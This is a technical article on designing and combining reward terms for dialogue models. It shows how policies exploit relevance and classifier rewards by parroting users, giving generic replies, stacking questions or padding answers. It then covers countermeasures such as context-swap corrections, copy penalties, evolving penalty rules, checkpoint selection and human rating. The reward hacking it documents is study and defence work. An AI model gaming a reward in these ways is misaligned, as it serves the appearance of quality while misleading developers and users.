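Here r_ref is the score of a reference reply to the same prompt. This version won 70.8% of comparisons, but clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their mean won 0%. Perhaps the mean rose with the policy's scores, which raised the ceiling too. That would be a reason to keep a similarity cap fixed. The smooth limit helped less with GRPO, which many current systems use.

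In the last column of the table, the designer weights the classifier much more heavily than similarity. The generic reply moves up to second place, because similarity was the only term on which it scored badly. A still ranks first, but its lead is only 0.09. Suppose, as before, that the original model is 1,000 times more likely to produce D than A, and that the KL penalty's weight β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of A over D by only about 2.5, so although A has the highest reward, the policy still produces D about 400 times as often as A. With equal weights and the cap, the figure is about 120.

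### Sums, products, thresholds and constraints

Designers still usually combine the terms in a fixed weighted sum, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). A sum lets the designer see what each term contributes and adjust it, but it also lets a high score on one term make up for a low score on another.

Multiplying the scores makes it harder for one to compensate for another, since a reply with a score near 0 on either term gets a total near 0. Multiplying doesn't prevent parroting by itself, because without the cap the product is 0.66 for B and 0.58 for A. With the cap, A leads with 0.56, B gets 0.43 and D gets 0.21. One mistaken score can also ruin a good reply's total. "Only for day trips" answers the question, but an encoder might give it a similarity of 0.1, and then even a perfect classifier score can't raise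 the product above 0.1. Standardising the scores causes another problem because it makes some of them negative, and two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so a reply that does badly on both terms can get a good total.

A threshold pays one reward only when another is high enough:

$$r_{\text{sim}}'=\begin{cases}r_{\text{sim}} & \text{if } g(c,y)\ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here g is the classifier's score. With t at 0.8, equal weights and no cap, A gets 0.78, D gets 0.56 and B gets 0.355. If the designer sets t at 0.7, B's classifier score of 0.71 is just high enough, and B again gets the highest score, 0.82. A small error in the classifier could have the same effect.

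There is good evidence that thresholds can work better than weights. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, but it had been 85.6% before training. For dialogue, this suggests giving the similarity reward, which is easy to earn, only to replies that pass a harder test. The maths test was a reliable check of the answer, though, while a coherence classifier is much less reliable, and D passes it easily.

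The last option is a constraint. The designer maximises a main reward, r_main, while keeping the average relevance score above a target τ. In practice, training uses a weight λ that adjusts itself:

$$R=r_{\text{main}}+\lambda\,(r_{\text{rel}}-\tau),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\tau-\bar r_{\text{rel}})\big)$$

Here r̄_rel is the recent average of the relevance score and η sets how fast λ changes. The weight λ rises while the average is below the target and falls once it is above, so the policy then gains little from increasing relevance further. Yang and colleagues describe a system that controls answer length this way.

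This suits relevance well, since people want enough of it rather than as much as possible. But the constraint applies to the average. A policy that alternated between B and E would average about 0.5 similarity, so it could meet a target of 0.5 by copying half its users' messages and ignoring the rest. Capping similarity at 0.60 before averaging would lower that average to 0.34.

### The context-swap test

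None of these methods does much about D, because the classifier itself rates D highly. A more direct approach is the context-swap test. When the scorer sees the same reply in unrelated contexts, the score of a specific reply should fall sharply, while that of a generic reply should hardly change. A designer can use the test to check a scorer, or turn it into a correction:

$$r_{\text{swap}}(c,y)=g(c,y)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}g(c'_k,y)$$

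Each c′_k is an unrelated context. Suppose A averages 0.05 on unrelated questions and D averages 0.82. Their corrected scores are 0.94 − 0.05 = 0.89 and 0.88 − 0.82 = 0.06, so A's lead grows from 0.06 to 0.83.

The result depends on which contexts the designer swaps in. D suits almost any question but few statements. If only one in seven of the unrelated contexts were a question, and D scored about 0 after the others, its average would be only 0.12 and its corrected score would be 0.76. Replacing questions with other questions is therefore better.

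Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, test reward models with a more thorough set of prompt swaps. They score each reply under random prompts, prompts of similar length, prompts with similar wording or meaning, and related prompts that ask for something else. They also use paraphrases of the original prompt, which should leave the score roughly unchanged. The related prompts are probably the most useful for dialogue, since a scorer that only matches vocabulary will pass a test with random prompts.

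Reward models can do badly on such tests. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of replies that a reward model had trained on and replaced their prompts with others from the dataset. The score gaps between the replies stayed centred on their original values, so the model was scoring the replies largely without regard to the prompt. Similarly, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that, for worked solutions to problems, deleting the question generally changed the scores less than deleting parts of the solution.

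A preference-trained reward model's scores aren't comparable between contexts, so the designer should use the same unrelated contexts for every reply sampled for a given message. The differences between contexts then add the same amount to each reply's score, and subtracting the group's average score as a baseline removes that amount.

A different correction subtracts the average score of other replies to the same prompt. It doesn't address generic replies, because it leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used it to select the top 30% of replies from many prompts, the average helpfulness of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale.

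The context-swap correction takes a lot of computation. With 16 sampled replies and four unrelated contexts, it requires 80 judgments per message instead of 16. That may be acceptable for a small classifier, but not for a large language model judge. Building the swaps into the reward model's training, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did in *RRM*, requires less computation. They added pairs in which a reply written for the prompt is preferred to one borrowed from another prompt, and pairs in which two borrowed replies tie. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The method targeted features such as length and formatting, so its effect on generic replies is less clear.

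The correction also wrongly penalizes replies that are appropriately short and common. Suppose a user asks whether a museum is open on Mondays and the model answers "Yes, it is." That reply might score 0.95 here and average 0.75 after other questions, leaving 0.20. "Yes, the museum is open on Mondays" might also score 0.95 here but average only 0.05 elsewhere, leaving 0.90. The policy would learn to restate the question in every answer. "I'm so sorry" after a bereavement has the same problem. Subtracting only half the average would reduce the effect and still leave A at 0.915 and D at 0.47.

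Mao and colleagues argue that a simple average over prompts doesn't properly isolate the part of a score that comes from the reply alone. For each pair of replies, they instead look for the fixed score difference that, once removed, leaves the model's preference between them evenly balanced across prompts. This method suits training reward models better than scoring individual replies.

### Penalising copies

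The museum example shows that the context-swap correction shares a weakness with mutual information, since words taken from the context make a reply more specific to it. B might average only 0.03 on unrelated questions and keep a score of 0.68. A designer who uses the correction therefore needs a separate penalty for copying. A simple measure is the share of the reply's word sequences that also occur in the context:

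$$\text{copy}(c,y)=\frac{\text{number of } n\text{-word sequences in } y \text{ that occur in } c}{\text{number of } n\text{-word sequences in } y}$$

When n is 3, reply B contains ten three-word sequences, such as "sister just moved", and six of them occur in the user's message. None of the other replies shares a three-word sequence with the message. This check misses the word list because the list puts the user's words in a new order, so the designer still has to rely on the classifier to give it a low score.

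Shi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Refine and Imitate*, used a similar penalty to train a chatbot to persuade people to donate to a children's charity. For each turn in a set of human conversations, the bot generated ten candidate replies, and a detector compared each one with every earlier sentence. The detector divided the number of distinct words the two shared by the number of distinct words across both, and flagged the reply if the result was 0.5 or more. By this measure, B scores 0.71 against the first sentence of the Lisbon message. Shi and colleagues also tried sentence embeddings, but found that counting words worked best.

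The rewards were as follows:

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| The human's actual reply | 10 |
| Acceptable, with a persuasion strategy | 3 |
| Acceptable, without one | 2 |
| Repetitive or inconsistent | −2 |
| Longer than 50 tokens | Further penalty of 3 |

The detector made an exception for useful repetition. If a user asked, "Can you remind me again how to donate?", the bot could repeat its earlier answer word for word. It could also repeat a question that the user hadn't answered.

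The evidence that this penalty worked is weak. After reinforcement learning, 84.4% of the bot's candidate replies passed the checks for repetition and inconsistency, compared with 85.3% for the version without reinforcement learning. Both versions filtered out bad candidates before replying. Users rated the trained version 3.50 out of 5 for avoiding repetition and the other 3.78, although only 50 people talked to each. Training lasted only 350 turns, and the large reward for human replies may have mattered more than the small penalty. The filter and a classifier that picked the most persuasive candidate seem to account for most of the bot's performance.

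Shi and colleagues had first tried using that classifier as a reward. It was 79.4% accurate and tended to favour common sentences, so the bot learned to produce them all the time. Like the score from DialoGPT's backward model, the classifier's score was useful for choosing among replies but harmful when the policy was trained on it.

A ban on repeating the user would be a mistake, because people repeat each other for good reasons. Kawamoto, Kamigaito and colleagues (2022) note in *Generating Repetitions with Appropriate Repeated Words* that repetition can show attention, confirm what someone said or express sympathy. In their example, a speaker says that a bear suddenly came out while they were driving, and the listener replies, "Oh. A bear came out!?" They paid people to write such replies to 5,085 Japanese utterances. On average, the replies reused about 36% of the words in the utterance.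 Since the replies were less than half as long as the utterances, reused words must have made up roughly four-fifths of a typical reply. A penalty for reusing single words would treat nearly all of these replies as parroting.

Which words a reply repeats matters more than how many. Kawamoto and colleagues consider "Oh, you ate pizza" a better reply to "Today's dinner was pizza" than "Oh, you ate today". Each reply repeats one content word, so counting shared words cannot distinguish them.

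Too strong a penalty can also bring back generic replies. Xi, Pu and Mao (2022), in *Taming Repetition in Dialogue Generation*, studied a Chinese chatbot whose replies shared an average of 3.51 words with the user's message, compared with 1.74 for human replies. They lowered the probability of words that had already appeared, without using reinforcement learning. A mild setting reduced the average to 1.52, close to the human figure. The strongest reduced it to 0.07 but made the replies less varied, and they found that settings with low variety produced more dull replies. Strong penalties could also produce nonsense. In their example, a user wants a hot dog and the bot replies, "There is no cold dog left", apparently because it has to avoid the word "hot".

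One solution was a classifier that decides from the context when the bot may repeat a word. Raters scored the suitability of its repetition at 2.61 out of 4, compared with 2.38 for a flat penalty and 3.58 for human replies. A reward can roughly approximate this by penalizing repetition only above a set amount, and not at all when the user asks to hear something again.

### The total, and the KL penalty

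With a free allowance of 0.2 for copying, one possible total is:

$$R=0.1\min(r_{\text{sim}},0.60)+0.9\,r_{\text{swap}}-\max(0,\ \text{copy}-0.2)$$

| Reply | Capped similarity | Corrected classifier score | Copied share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, useful | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.861 |
| B, parroting | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.6 | 0.272 |
| C, word list | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.528 |
| D, generic | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.078 |
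| E, off topic | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.008 |

A now leads D by 0.783. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A over D by about 2,500, so the policy produces A, the useful reply, about 2.5 times as often as D, the generic one. This is the first scheme to overcome the original model's preference for D.

It also ranks a list of words above a bland but polite reply, which few people would do. The KL penalty should discourage such lists, since the original model would rarely write one.

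The designer chose these terms after seeing all five replies, but training will produce others. If the policy adds the "How lovely that you're visiting your sister" opening to reply A, the copy penalty misses it because that sentence shares no three-word sequence with the user's message. The context-swap correction may even reward it for being specific. Yang and colleagues warn that every term added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

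Doubling every reward weight has the same effect as halving the penalty weight β, so a designer who adds a term or changes the scale must choose β again. The penalty improved the ratings of Jaques and colleagues' bots. Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered reward scores but improved replies.

Even with a KL penalty, a model can be trained for too long. Shi and colleagues used one, but their bot kept moving further from the original model. Its predictions of human replies improved at first and then got worse, and the best version came from the seventh of 35 rounds of training.

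## Testing for exploitation between rounds of human rating

Even a carefully combined reward scores some replies too highly, and human ratings usually arrive too late to stop a policy from learning to produce them during training. Between rounds of rating, developers can use checks that take less effort: scoring known bad replies before training, watching how the policy's writing changes during it, and having people talk to the model afterwards. The main sign of exploitation is a relevance score that rises while people's ratings of contingency stay flat or fall.

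### Before training: score known bad replies

The developers keep a few hundred real conversations out of training. For each one, they make several bad replies and check whether any of them gets a higher reward than the reply a person gave.

| Bad reply | How to make it | Lisbon example |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Repeat the last message, with and without changed pronouns | Reply B |
| Word list | Keep only the nouns and names | Reply C |
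| Generic reply | Draw from a fixed list | Reply D |
| Stock question | Ask the same thing in every conversation | "What's your favourite food?" |
| Reply to another conversation | Exchange replies between conversations | Reply E |
| Borrowed words | Reuse the user's words in a reply that doesn't fit | "May I borrow your car while you're visiting?" |
| Padded answer | Add a restatement to a good reply | "How lovely that you're visiting your sister", then reply A |

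Developers can fill the borrowed-words row with replies that Sai and colleagues collected from annotators. The padded answer isn't really a bad reply, so they should compare it with the same answer without the opening.

Developers should test the complete reward, since a similarity term alone will always fail. For each kind of bad reply, they should measure the share of conversations in which the reward scores it above the real reply. That share won't be zero for generic replies, because a generic reply is sometimes the right one. But a reward that scores copied replies above real ones in, say, a tenth of conversations isn't ready for training.

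Many published scores would fail a test for exploitation. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) tested six automatic scores on three datasets. Replies that copied the context scored higher than human replies in 12 of the 18 combinations of score and dataset. On DailyDialog, for example, one score averaged 0.811 for copies and 0.409 for human replies.

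Only one of the six, ATT, consistently gave copies low scores. Deriu and colleagues also trained a Facebook chatbot on each score by reinforcement learning, and in 13 of the 18 combinations of score and dataset it learned to give one fixed reply to everything. Several of these replies ended with a stock question, such as "what do you like to do in your spare time?" With ATT on DailyDialog, the chatbot learned a jumble of exclamation marks and broken phrases that scored 0.435, against 0.0006 for human replies, which is a worse flaw than rewarding copies. People writing a test set would be unlikely to think of such a reply. A short training run against the reward, without a KL penalty, is therefore worth doing, and whatever it produces should be added to the list.

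### During training: watch how the writing changes

Every so often, the developers have the policy answer the same held-out conversations and compare its replies with those of the original model. Each exploit should leave a different trace. These are the likely effects, with a dash where the direction is unclear:

| Exploit | Copying | Variety of wording | Length | Share with a question | Sensitivity to context |
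|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parroting | Up | – | – | – | Up |
| Generic replies | – | Down | Down | – | Down |
| Stock question | – | Down | – | Up | Down |
| Restating, then answering | Up | – | Up | – | Up |

Sensitivity to context is the context-swap test applied to the policy's own probabilities. It can't serve as the only check, because parroting raises it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracking how unpredictable the policy's word choices are, the share of distinct word sequences, and the spread of the rewards. If all three fall together, the policy is probably collapsing into a few high-scoring replies. But these measures can miss parroting, which kept the wording varied in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

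Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, ran an early sensitivity test on finished models. They disturbed the history in ten ways and measured how much worse the models became at predicting the real next reply. Their measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the real words a higher probability. On DailyDialog, perplexity started at about 29 or 30 for the two models below and rose by these amounts:

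| Change to the history | Recurrent network with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last turn | 4.76 | 3.28 |
| Remove the last turn | 4.84 | 2.43 |
| Reverse the order of the turns | 3.31 | 1.25 |
| Shuffle the words within every turn | 2.82 | 0.15 |

Shuffling the words hardly affected the Transformer, so it may have been ignoring word order in the history. A backward model that also ignored word order would barely penalize reply C.

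These networks had only two layers. Also, a small change doesn't always mean that a model doesn't use the history, since the last message is often enough. Sankar and colleagues also used a game in which two speakers work out which friend they have in common. In that game, keeping only the last turn raised the Transformer's perplexity from 10.6 to 30.7.

More capable models show the same dependence on the kind of message. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer messages from 350 real conversations with different amounts of history. For all four models, a GPT-5 judge rated replies based on only the previous exchange about as on-topic as those based on the full history, and replies based on no history clearly worse. About 36% of the users' later messages made sense on their own. A sensitivity test should therefore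 concentrate on messages that depend on earlier ones, because the rest will dilute the result.

Huang and colleagues also found models relying too heavily on their own earlier replies. In one case, a user asked for code that used one method of mapping data, and later for code that used another. The model kept a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug. A language model judge found errors of this general kind in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies. Such a reply closely resembles the conversation, so a relevance term that compares it with the whole history could reward the mistake.

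Averages can also hide the effect of a few decisive replies. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the models answer the final message again. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some might have improved on a second attempt anyway, so the figure is probably a little high. Still, developers should read the conversations with the largest changes as well as track the average.

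### Turning exploits into penalties

Fixed measures can only reveal exploits that somebody thought to measure. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, have a language model look for new ones while training continues. Their method, Dynalize, works like this:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies, two for each of 16 prompts. It sees their reward scores and which ones scored above average for their prompt.
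2. It looks for flaws in the high-scoring replies and describes each one as a rule that a judge could check on a single reply. It must find the flaw under at least two prompts.
3. A second check discards rules that duplicate existing ones. At most one new rule takes effect each time.
4. A smaller model checks every new reply against the current rules, and training subtracts a penalty for each rule a reply breaks. A rule lapses when none of the sampled replies breaks it.

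The reward at training step t is:

$$r_t(c,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(c,y)-\lambda\sum_{j\in\mathcal B_t}h_j(c,y)$$

Here r_RM is the reward model's score, B_t is the current set of rules, and h_j is 1 if the reply breaks rule j and 0 otherwise. The penalty weight λ was 0.5, so a reply that broke two rules would need an r_RM more than 1.0 above that of a reply to the same message that broke none to get a higher total reward.

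Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counselling clients and writing stories. For counselling, they used a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. They measured quality separately with MindEval, in which a judge rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and with a story-writing benchmark scored out of 100.

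| Task and reward | Best version | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

On both tasks, the policy with the higher reward score wrote worse replies. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic".

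Language models played the clients and did all the judging, and nobody tested whether people preferred talking to the resulting model. One model both proposed the rules and gave the main MindEval scores, but scores from two other judge models also showed an improvement from the penalties, which makes bias in the main scores less likely.

Many of the rules concern relevance, though the reward model was meant to judge overall quality:

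| Behaviour the rule penalises | Problem with relevance |
|---|---|
| Asking two or more questions at once | Demands more answers without responding more closely |
| Restating the user's message at length before a question | Mild parroting |
| Reciting details from earlier in the conversation | Parroting the history |
| Turning to future plans when the user was discussing the present | Keeps the subject but doesn't follow from the message |
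| Raising something unconnected to the last message | Off topic |
| Repeating a line of the prompt throughout a story | Copying |

Other rules covered matters of style, such as too many dashes.

In one published example, a client says they smiled because they met their wife after her dentist's appointment and had ice cream. The policy trained without penalties restates this but misunderstands it, asking what she was like "on that first date". The policy trained with penalties also restates it, then asks whether the place was special or the outing spontaneous. A similarity score might well have rated both responses highly.

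Baldo and colleagues hoped that training on longer conversations might solve the problem by itself, since a reward model given three earlier replies that opened with "Okay" might score a fourth one lower. They had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated client and used the average score as the reward. Without penalties, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Stacked questions appeared here too, perhaps because the reward model still scored each reply separately, so the policy could get high scores for stacked questions in four replies as easily as in one.

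The penalties can also fall on acceptable replies, because the judge applies each rule to one reply at a time. Restating a client's concern can be good counselling, and opening with "Okay" is harmless until most replies do it. The method also can't detect an exploit until the policy has started using it.

### After training: have people talk to the model

Rating single replies in fixed contexts is cheaper than rating live conversations, but *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) points out that it misses repetition, inconsistency and poor memory. These faults matter for newer models too. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that performance fell by 30–40% on average, even for strong models, when users revealed a task over several turns instead of all at once.

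Letting people choose between two models during a conversation may be a good way to test contingency. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared this method with four others. At each turn, the rater saw one reply from each model and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. One test compared a chatbot with a version that wasn't trained on dialogue data and often made less sense in context. The full chatbot won most of the turns in 93% of conversations. When other people read finished conversations side by side, they preferred it only 70% of the time.

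Side-by-side comparison also makes length more noticeable. When two chatbots differed only in whether they had a minimum reply length, raters using these methods tended to favour the longer replies. A policy that has learned to pad its answers could therefore win, so developers should also compare the models on replies of similar length.

Smith and colleagues found that ratings of single models depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different workers were available. Developers should therefore test the original model again alongside each new version instead of reusing its old scores. Later turns also seemed to affect raters' final verdicts more than earlier ones, so raters will score a bot too highly if the conversation ends before it starts repeating itself.

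### How many ratings to collect

Suppose the developers ask each person for one contingency rating out of 5 and want to detect a difference of 0.3 between two models. They choose 80% power, meaning that they would detect a real difference of that size four times in five. They also choose 5% significance, so that they would wrongly report a difference one time in 20 if there were none. With a standard deviation σ of 1.2 and a difference δ of 0.3, the number of ratings needed per model is:

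$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times 7.84\times 1.44}{0.09}\approx 251$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. A standard deviation of 1.2 is realistic, since Smith and colleagues found values between 0.8 and 1.3 for similar 5-point ratings. Halving the difference to 0.15 would quadruple the required sample size to about 1,000.

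The calculation assumes independent ratings. If each person rates five conversations with the same model, and two ratings by one person have a correlation of 0.2, the developers need 1.8 times as many ratings, or about 450. Having everyone rate both models usually helps, because a harsh rater then lowers both models' scores.

In a small study, a decline can easily look like a flat result. By the same calculation, 68 ratings per model, the average for this kind of rating in Smith and colleagues' study, are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 or more. Even with 250 ratings, a measured difference of zero has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way.

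### Which version to keep

Developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. These illustrative results show the pattern they should look for:

| Checkpoint | Relevance score | Contingency rating | Copied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 3.4 | 0.04 |
| Step 50 | 0.64 | 3.8 | 0.05 |
| Step 100 | 0.73 | 3.9 | 0.11 |
| Step 150 | 0.81 | 3.4 | 0.24 |

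The last checkpoint has the highest relevance score but has lost all the improvement in human ratings that came from training. With 250 ratings per checkpoint, the gap between steps 50 and 100 is too small to trust. Step 50 is the safer choice because it has moved less from the original model and copying hasn't started to rise.

If contingency stays flat from the start, people may already be giving the original model close to full marks. If so, the relevance term has little left to improve, and the developers can reduce its weight or drop it.

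Choosing an earlier checkpoint can undo much of the damage. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, the best checkpoint trained without penalties scored 0.30 higher than the average for late checkpoints, two-thirds of the advantage that penalties gave late in training. But the best of many checkpoints often owes its score partly to luck, so developers should have new raters test the one they choose. Rating every checkpoint would be expensive, so developers can use the automatic measures to narrow the choice to two or three.

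The next round should probably start from the original model, not the latest policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of collecting preferences, retraining the reward model and training the policy. Exploitation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Starting again from the original model and training the reward model on all the preferences so far worked best. Policies that continued from an over-trained version often failed to recover. The policy had only 410 million parameters and a larger reward model replaced the human raters, so the number of rounds may not carry over to other systems.

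### What new ratings can and cannot correct

A new round of ratings trains the reward model on the kinds of replies the policy has recently learned to produce. This can correct errors caused by the absence of such replies from the earlier data, but it may leave others. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model after adding about 15,000 comparisons, aimed at the exploits they had found, to the original 30,000. A policy trained on the new model still exploited it. They describe the new exploits as mostly different, but stacked questions and long restatements both returned. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary test comparisons had barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so it did not indicate whether a policy could exploit the model.

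New ratings can't correct a bias that the raters share, such as the tolerance of generic replies that See and colleagues suspected and Adiwardana and colleagues observed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour text to which language models assign higher probability, even among equally correct answers. A reward model that predicted their preferences perfectly would keep that bias, and more ratings of the same kind would only measure it more precisely.

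Some ratings may not express a preference. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people who rate greetings and routine exchanges often give a score only because the task demands one. It recommends leaving out such material or asking only whether it is acceptable. It also warns that hurried raters judge by superficial features and that raters interpret vague criteria differently. "Did the reply respond to what you said?" is therefore a better question than "Was the reply relevant?", and raters need a "can't tell" option. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that a person's judgments shift during a session. Randomising the order of the models would stop such a shift from favouring one of them.

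Developers can measure how much raters tolerate generic replies by including a generic bot in every round, without telling the raters which bot it is. If this bot's contingency ratings are close to the new model's, developers should change the question or the instructions before training on the ratings. Even attentive raters will miss some habits, because a person who has one conversation with the model can't know, for example, that 60% of its replies to everyone else also begin with "Okay".
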